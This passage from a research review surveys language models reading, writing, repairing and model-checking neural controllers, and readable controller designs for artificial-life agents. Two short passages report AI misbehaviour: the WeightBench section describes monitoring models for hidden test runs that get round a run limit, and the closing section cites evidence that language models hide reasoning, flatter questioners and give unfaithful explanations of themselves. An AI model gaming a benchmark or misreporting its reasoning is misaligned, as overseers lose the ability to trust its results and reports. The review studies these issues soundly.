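Each network implements a state machine, which is a list of states that gives the move to make in each state and the next state after each possible opponent's move. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, needs two states. Crayton gave the weights to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-size open model, without tools, and asked it to write down the machine. A program then compared each answer with the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves, about 2,000 in all. Of the 66 answers, 62 were right on every sequence, and 61 of these described the same machine, apart from how the states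 were numbered.

In a second test, the model had to give the network's move after each of 15 opponent histories. It got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies, whereas random guessing would do so on average once in 32,768 tries.

This is a cleaner test of reading than naming a game. All the networks have the same shape, so the shape provides no clue. Some of the machines in the second test were random, with no name to remember, and the model still got 10 of 12 replies right on those. Crayton also disguised some networks by reordering and rescaling their neurons, and trained others by gradient descent instead of building them by rule. The model recovered the machine in all 18 replies about the trained networks. To get a move right, it had to work out what the weights do with a sequence of inputs. Ahmed saw no sign of this in the image classifiers.

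These networks are also easy because their inputs take only a few values and their machines have few states. Training failed to produce exact copies of the two largest machines, so the trained networks cover only the simpler ones. Oksanen cites Liu and Yang (2026), who found that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. Without tools, then, language models have recovered complete policies from trained networks of about a thousand weights, but from trained networks of 13,000 to 17,000 weights they have recovered mainly layouts or important inputs.

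### Turning rules into weights

When a language model writes a controller, it usually chooses a strategy first and then translates it into weights. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives a recipe for simple rules. If a sensor reading f is a whole number, two neurons can test whether it is at least c:

relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

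For c = 3, a reading of 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a reading of 3 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a reading of 5 gives 3 − 2 = 1. A neuron in the next layer can combine two such tests, g₁ and g₂, as relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. A large weight from that neuron to an output then makes the agent take the corresponding action.

Some tasks need even less. For CartPole, Claude used only six non-zero numbers out of 4,610 and reached the maximum score in each of Kundu's three attempts. Its controller calculates

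s = 1.0x + 1.7ẋ + 19θ + 3.5θ̇

from the cart's position x, the pole's angle θ and their rates of change, and pushes right if s is positive and left if it is negative. This is a textbook formula from control theory. Claude did worse at Acrobot, for which it had no equally good formula. Its best network took about 173 steps on average to swing the arm up, and a network trained for 100,000 steps took about 91. When Kundu let Claude test its Acrobot network on 25 batches of episodes and revise it, the average fell to about 83.

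Goworek and colleagues found strong evidence that networks written by language models are programs expressed as weights. They asked Astra and Claude to translate the network Astra had written for Breakout into Python. The models could use code to analyse the weights but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Only about 4% of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. It predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks. Astra also wrote equally good networks for two versions of Breakout that the team had invented, one mirrored and one upside-down, so it had not simply remembered a network.

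The method does poorly on tasks that no short program can solve. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks that recognise handwritten digits. These networks were right about 50% of the time, compared with 82% for a program that matches each image to the average picture of each digit, and 97% for a trained network of the same design.

Weights are hard for language models to write correctly, even when a program for the task exists. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested nine language models on 20 unpublished puzzle games. The models had to set the 57,289 weights of a recurrent controller and were scored on levels they had not seen. With feedback, Astra's controllers succeeded in 56% of attempts, while its Python programs succeeded in all of them. Length is also an obstacle. Gross used networks with hidden layers of 32 neurons, and 40 of 95 replies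 had tables of the wrong shape, nearly always because the model had written 30, 31, 33 or 34 rows instead of 32. In Crayton's experiment, the model described an optimal strategy in all 20 replies when it could write a state machine, but in only 13 of 20 when it had to write out every weight.

### Repair or replacement

Kundu's repairs look like the most useful result for someone with a faulty agent. For MountainCar, where the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed, Kundu trained a controller that pushed right at every step and never reached the flag. Claude received the controller's weights, the task's source code and a recording of one episode, but could not test its edits. Each of its five edits raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9% over 1,024 episodes, and the best one reached 100% while changing 1.5% of the weights. A second controller made the LunarLander craft hover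 until time ran out. Claude's best edit landed it between the flags in 85.6% of episodes, up from 0%.

Claude's diagnoses were right. It saw that the output layer of the MountainCar controller always favoured pushing right, and that the LunarLander controller held its vertical speed at zero and hardly responded to height. But its edits did not correct what the networks had learned. In MountainCar, Claude turned one hidden neuron into

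h = tanh(1000v)

where v is the car's velocity. At a velocity of only 0.003, h is already 0.995, so the neuron in effect reports which way the car is moving. Claude then wired it to push the car in that direction, a textbook solution. In LunarLander, it rebuilt from memory the example controller that comes with the software, which lands between the flags 80.3% of the time on the same episodes. Nine of the ten edits switched off the trained neurons, and the tenth left them connected but gave the new neuron enough weight to overrule them.

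The change to the MIT team's car is closer to a true repair. Astra kept the trained network and routed extra signals through a few neurons to get the car over the ramp. After the ramp, these signals stop and the original network controls the car again.

Crayton tested whether a language model could repair a network when it had no textbook solution to rely on. Each of six networks played well except in one state, where Crayton had changed its move. The model received the weights and a description of the opponents, but no score and no recorded game. The fault involved two of the 1,218 weights. Of the model's 18 replies, 4 repaired the network, 5 correctly named the round where play first went wrong, and only 2 did both. The typical edit changed one weight. Crayton suspected that the words "one output" in the question had encouraged this and rephrased the question. The typical edit then changed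 two weights, but only 2 of 18 repairs succeeded.

The same language model had read such networks almost perfectly, so working out what a network does is apparently not enough to fix it. The evidence comes from only one model and six faulty networks, but the contrast with Kundu's results is easy to explain, because correcting one state requires finding the responsible weights and calculating new values for them, which is unnecessary when replacing a policy with a better one.

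Feedback from simulated test runs helps language models repair controllers. Oksanen took a steering controller trained for one tractor and asked two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable, to adapt it to another tractor with slower steering. Without test runs, Fable's repair succeeded only occasionally. With 25 test runs, both models produced working controllers, which then steered the real tractor without human intervention. One model edited the trained network, and the other replaced it.

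*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compares these abilities on 42 tasks. Its software limits how often a language model may run the network, monitors the model's calculations for hidden test runs, and gives suspicious attempts a score of zero until someone reviews them. Scores range from 0 to 1 and fall if an edit damages the network's other abilities. For example, a 10% loss in those abilities reduces the score by 20%.

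| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Writing from zero | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repair | 0.404 | 0.571 |

GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only 9 of the 13 repair tasks, so its repair score is not strictly comparable. Both models scored lowest on repair, as Crayton's results would suggest, but the benchmark's averages combine controllers with much larger language models. In another group of tasks, the models had to recognise impossible edits. Claude scored 0.492, which Marasini and colleagues consider no better than guessing. Someone who asks for an impossible change to an agent may therefore get a confident edit instead of a warning.

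### Checking an edited policy

Because the edits were unreliable, Gross checked each finished policy with a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability that a system meets a requirement. Simulation only estimates this probability from a sample of runs. The checker starts from the agent's first state, gets the controller's action, follows every possible outcome and repeats this until it has covered every state the agent can reach.

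Two open language models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, wrote controllers for three small tasks. All 18 first drafts achieved the highest probability of success that any policy could. One of the tasks is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that has to complete two trips and refuel on the way. Gross then added a safety requirement:

P≥1 ( ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 )

In words, the taxi must be certain to complete both trips, and until then it must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. (U stands for "until", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and".)

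In one run, the first draft of the controller met this requirement, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of all states. The program showed the language model some of the states where the controller was wrong, and the model edited the weights. The controller then chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, but its probability of meeting the requirement dropped from 1 to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model restored the probability to 1.

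A taxi that always starts from the same place visits few of the possible states. The first draft made many mistakes, but only in states that it never reached or where they did no harm, while the edited controller made at least one serious mistake on its route. An average over all states is therefore a poor test of an edit in a closed loop. A controller that passes the check may also fail at a different task. When Gross tested the six taxi controllers written for two ordinary trips on a third trip, four always completed it and two never did.

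The method requires a controller without memory and an exact model of the world with a limited number of states, at most 16,496 in these experiments. Many simulated agents have continuous positions and recurrent networks, so they would need other tools.

### Tiny changes that ruin a controller

Some written controllers stop working after changes far too small to notice in a printout. Lehmann took 18 of the recurrent controllers for puzzle games and added random noise to their weights, scaled to the typical size of the weights in each weight table. For a typical weight of 1, the smallest noise in the results below is about 0.0000001. The numbers are the share of attempts at new levels that succeeded. The last column is for networks whose architecture the language models had also designed.

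| Noise | All weights | Non-zero weights only | Model's own architecture, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

About 97% of the weights in these recurrent controllers are exactly zero, and at the smallest noise level most of the damage came from disturbing those zeros. Repetition may increase the damage, because the controller passes its signals through the same block of weights 128 times at each step. An error that grew by 15% on every pass would end up nearly 60 million times as large, so an error of 10⁻⁷ would become about 6.

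Because of this fragility, Lehmann could not improve the controllers by further training. PPO reduced the success rate to 0.04 by the first checkpoint, and a random change of the same size reduced it to 0.06. When Lehmann asked three language models for weights that would withstand noise, two produced controllers that tolerated about 10,000 times as much. PPO still ruined these controllers, because its first update was 10 to 100 times larger than before.

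Other written controllers are less sensitive to small weight changes. Changing the 1000 in tanh(1000v) to 1100 would make almost no difference to the MountainCar controller, and Oksanen found that the written tractor controllers were a good starting point for gradient descent. The risk is probably greatest in recurrent controllers that repeat a calculation many times. It would matter to anyone starting an evolutionary run from a written controller, since mutation also makes small random changes to the weights.

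### Evolved controllers and populations

No language model in these experiments was asked to explain an evolved controller. The networks were written by language models, built by rule or trained by gradient descent. Crayton's trained recurrent networks are the closest case, but their whole behaviour fits in a short table of states and moves. A CTRNN may have no such table to recover, because it has graded states that change at different speeds and its sensor readings can take any value. Its next sensor reading also depends on the agent's body and last movement, whereas Crayton's model only had to answer for given sequences of opponent moves.

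The approach could still be tested on evolved agents in a similar way. A researcher could give a language model the weights of a foraging agent and ask which neuron to clamp to make the agent stop exploring, or how the agent would respond to a given series of sensor readings. Running the simulation would show whether the model's answers were right. The agent would have to be newly evolved, because the model may have read published analyses of older ones.

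The cost of asking a language model about every agent is a moderate obstacle for large populations. Kundu's 30 questions about Atari networks cost $5.93, or about 20 cents each. The agents in Bejjani and colleagues' ecologies have controllers of similar size, so one question about each of 60,000 agents would cost roughly $12,000. Small swarms would be much cheaper. A hundred of Giardini and colleagues' agents have 11,300 controller numbers in total, fewer than one of Kundu's Atari networks, so the whole swarm would fit into a single question. It is unknown whether a language model could tell from those numbers that the agents will form a lane or a flock.

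## Controllers designed to be readable

A designer can make a controller readable by giving each part of the network a set role, keeping the network very small, or replacing it with a program that people can read. If the designer fixes the meaning of each part in advance, nobody has to work it out later. All three approaches limit what training or evolution can produce, so they may reduce performance.

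### A walking network with labelled neurons

*Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) describes GOLLUM, a controller for a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Its neurons form columns and layers. Each column stands for a skill, such as walking on a flat floor or climbing a slope, and contains four actions, two for the swing phase of a step and two for when the foot is on the ground. Each layer has one job, such as recognising the situation, keeping track of the current action or setting the joints.

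The designers chose the weights that keep track of the action, and learning never changes them. In each column, four neurons form a ring and become active one at a time. Each has a bias of −13 and a connection of 20 to itself, so an active neuron stays active, because 20 − 13 = 7 and σ(7) is above 0.999. It sends 7 directly to the next neuron and up to 7 more through a slower, smoothed signal. Either signal alone is too weak to activate the next neuron, since 7 − 13 = −6. Together they bring its total input to 1, and its self-connection then drives it to full activity. That neuron then sends −26 back, which turns the previous one off. Where the robot can change skill, the sensors supply the second 7 in place of the smoothed signal.

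Learning sets the output weights. The command to motor j is

Mⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ Pₖ

where Pₖ is the activity of the neuron for action k, which is high during that action and near zero otherwise. In one example, the weight from neuron 4 to motor 1 is about −0.8, so motor 1 moves to position −0.8 in the fourth action of the first skill. In an ordinary network, a weight of −0.8 would show only that one neuron inhibits another. Here it is a target position, and changing it changes the robot's posture at a known moment. Reading becomes a little harder when skills share actions. The second skill borrows from the first, so its command to motor 1 adds contributions from neurons 5 and 1.

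The robot starts with one column. It adds another when its reward falls below the range it has learned to expect and its sensor readings also leave their expected range. Only the active column's output weights change, which protects the older skills. The robot built five columns for six surfaces, from a hard floor to gravel, because it reused the hard-floor column on rough paving. In another test, it walked on a level floor, then on slopes of up to 25 degrees, then on the level floor again. Its reward was 1.8 when it returned to the level floor and later rose to 2.6. With a single column, the reward stayed at about 0.4.

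On a flat floor, the robot using GOLLUM reached almost 10 centimetres per second after 200 short episodes. In simulation, another rhythm-based controller reached 5 and two deep networks reached 2 in the same number of episodes. This shows that GOLLUM learns quickly, but not that it walks better in the end, because deep networks usually train for far longer.

To measure readability, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong fitted decision trees to the controllers' behaviour. GOLLUM's trees had about 70% fewer nodes than those of the other controllers. They also edited the network by raising one speed parameter, which made the robot step faster without retraining, but they did not test whether people understood the network. The built-in rhythm suits walking, but an agent that has to compare two objects or remember where food was would need a different layout, which someone would have to design first.

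### Fewer connections

NEAT, the algorithm in Technion's project, leaves the roles open. It starts with minimal networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. Growth alone does not remove parts that have become useless, but a researcher can encourage their removal by charging for each connection:

adjusted fitness = fitness − λ × number of connections

If the penalty λ is 0.1 per connection, a connection that raises fitness by only 0.05 lowers the overall score, so mutants without it have an advantage. Gaier and Ha's search for weight-agnostic networks applied a similar pressure against extra connections. The Technion team also looked for small structures that recur across evolutionary runs, such as a "protractor" that gives the vehicle its angle to a light.

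*An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (Matteini, 2018) treats neural controllers as black boxes unless they are very small. But size is only a rough guide to readability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) separates the effort of following one decision from the effort of reading the whole controller. A decision tree seven questions deep can have 127 questions, but a reader has to answer only seven to find an action. A network with four inputs, two layers of four neurons and two outputs is shorter to read in full, with 50 weights and biases, but its decisions are harder to follow because all 50 can affect each one.

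A neuron in a small network may also lack a single meaning. Candadai and Izquierdo's agent had only two interneurons, and both served two unrelated tasks. Removing connections helps most when it eliminates duplicate and idle parts, and less when it forces the remaining neurons to do several jobs.

Pruning can also remove a connection that matters only in rare situations, such as the difficult trials in Goldenberg and colleagues' experiment, because losing it hardly changes the average score. A researcher who prunes a finished network therefore has to test the pruned network on rare cases before using it to explain the original. If the pruned network replaces the original as the agent's controller, the explanation describes the network in use, even if pruning changed how the agent behaves in rare cases.

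### Programs fitted to networks

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, replaced a network that drives a simulated racing car with a short program. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, then wrote a template, called a "sketch", to limit the search for a program. The search started with a program that imitated the network, tried similar programs and kept the one whose actions were closest to the network's.

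After each round, the current program drives a lap, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the program met. The search adds these situations to the set it uses to compare programs with the network. This step is necessary because a slightly wrong program soon reaches parts of the track where the network never drives. Without it, the search found no program within its 12-hour limit that could finish a race.

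One of the resulting programs sets the car's acceleration to

a = 3.97e + 0.01Σe + 48.79(r′ − r)

where r is the engine-speed reading, r′ is the previous reading, e is the target minus r, and Σe adds up the last five values of e. The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line and 0.40 otherwise. If the reading has been steady at 0.40, the result is about 0.16 on the centre line and zero elsewhere. The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors.

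A reader can also see which parts of the program may matter little. The car's position normally ranges from −1 to 1, so the car is probably rarely within 0.001 of the centre. Verma and colleagues also searched for programs with no "if", and on the easier track the best one was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap.

The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds on the tracks used for training.

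| Controller | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program fitted to the network | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07 | None within 12 hours |

The program was slower than the network, but it finished races on four unfamiliar tracks, and the network crashed on all four. Verma and colleagues credited the program's restricted form. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the program finished because it drove more slowly. They halved the reward for speed and trained new networks. Only four of the 15 networks trained on the harder track learned to complete a lap, but all four also finished both unfamiliar test tracks. They averaged 2:24 on the training track, faster than the program. Of the networks that learned to complete a lap on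 an easier track, 76% finished one of their two test tracks and 69% finished the other.

The retest largely removes the program's advantage on new tracks, although the cautious networks often failed to learn at all. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that programs will have a clearer advantage on tasks that need an organised memory, such as a list of places still to visit. In their sparse maze, a program scored 1.00 and a recurrent network 0.09. But the program, a standard search algorithm, assumes the agent can jump between distant squares, so the comparison is not quite fair.

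### Programs evolved directly

Genetic programming evolves formulas or programs by mutation and selection, without needing a network. On the pole-balancing task, *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) compares formulas evolved directly for performance with formulas fitted to a trained network. The directly evolved formulas did better at almost every level of complexity. A network's policy may be hard to copy with a short formula, even when a different short formula would do the task well. Fitting can still work on other small tasks. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports simple programs, extracted from a network, that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the network does. On the racing track, the search needed the network's guidance.

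Evolved programs can become unreadable too, because they tend to collect code that does nothing. Cartesian genetic programming reduces this problem by storing each program as a graph whose nodes apply operations to inputs or earlier results. Nodes with no path to the output have no effect, so a reader can ignore them. *Continuous On-line Evolution of Agent Behaviours with Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2014) uses such graphs to control agents' movement in a two-dimensional world. Other formats include decision trees, which Custode and Iacca evolved, according to *BASIL* (2025), and finite state machines whose states are ready-made behaviours.

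### Does readability cost performance?

*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with networks on 14 games of chasing, hiding, navigating and throwing. A language model wrote a program with one gap, and a search tool tried every allowed expression up to a certain size in that gap. The model then revised the program, and the process repeated for 20 minutes per game. The networks trained with PPO for 100 million frames, which took 140 minutes on average.

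The programs scored higher than the networks in ten games on the paper's main measure, lower in three, and the same in one. The networks had a higher average because of very large wins in two games. In one of these, both kinds of agent learned to circle a button and press it repeatedly, but the readable programming language prevented the programs from pressing it as rapidly as the networks. The main measure favours the programs because it counts only an agent's worst result over several random levels. The search selected programs by that result, whereas PPO normally improves the average.

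Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small controllers to imitate large networks. They translated the controllers into plain Python and measured readability by running time and file size. These measures are proxies for human understanding, but the results broadly agreed with earlier user studies. The format with the best balance of reward and readability varied by task. It was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a decision tree for Pong. In the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180 input numbers, none of the controllers reached the required score. Small networks were among those that failed, so the limit seems to be the controllers' size rather than whether they are networks or programs.

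The number of actions also matters. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026), which uses graphs of small programs to control simulated robots, acknowledges that deep reinforcement learning becomes superior as the number of actions grows. A readable controller therefore need not perform worse on a task with few inputs and actions, but the loss in performance is likely to grow as agents' senses and bodies become more complex. The loss may be small for many artificial-life agents, which have a few sensors and two motors.

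### Readable agents in a group

Game designers and roboticists often use behaviour trees, whose end points are conditions and actions. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a "selector" node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. A robot in a swarm might have a selector with three branches: turn away if an obstacle is close, steer towards a neighbour if one is in view, and otherwise drive forward. Anyone can tell from this tree what a robot will do for given sensor readings. But as with the simulated flock Boids, the rules alone do not show what the group will do, for example whether it will gather in one cluster or several.

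Even a single agent's behaviour can be unclear from its program. In Gumin and colleagues' maze game, the best program has no memory or map. When the way to the goal is blocked, it picks a direction by multiplying the free distance in that direction by two measures of how well the direction leads to or around the goal. Gumin and colleagues learned from test runs that the agent escapes narrow dead ends, and could then explain this by its preference for long open paths. They warn that wider dead ends may trap it.

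Readable parts make experiments on a group easier. A researcher can delete the branch that handles neighbours from every robot's tree and see whether clusters still form. In an evolved neural swarm, the researcher would first have to find the weights with the same function, and those weights might differ between agents.

### Agents that answer questions

Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, take the opposite approach and propose artificial-life agents that are complicated inside but interact in plain language. Each agent would be a language model with a lasting memory, shared tools and the ability to act without a prompt. Researchers could read the agents' messages and memory files and ask the agents why they acted. They could also study the agents' behaviour, the influence of particular inputs, the concepts and circuits inside the model, and the traces that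 agents leave in their world. In TerraLingua, an existing simulation that the paper reviews, agents have limited resources and lifespans, and an "AI Anthropologist" reconstructs their society's history from logs and the objects they leave behind.

Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's account of itself may not match what drives it. They cite evidence that language models can hide their reasoning, flatter the questioner and give unfaithful step-by-step explanations, along with evidence that models have a limited ability to report on their internal states. They recommend checking an agent's answers against other evidence.

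Simulation offers a good way to test an agent's explanation of its behaviour. Suppose an agent explains that it went north because another agent had reported food there. A researcher can restore the earlier state, delete the report from the agent's memory and rerun the simulation several times. If the agent still usually goes north, the report was not necessary, though it may have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient, like the redundant neurons in a lesion experiment. Asking a copy of the agent for the explanation would prevent the conversation from changing the original's later behaviour.

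Language also makes it harder to tell where a group's behaviour comes from. The agents learn social habits from their training text, so a custom that spreads through the population may not have arisen from their interactions. A population whose members cannot exchange messages or see one another's traces would serve as a null model. If its members adopt the same custom, interaction was not needed to produce it.
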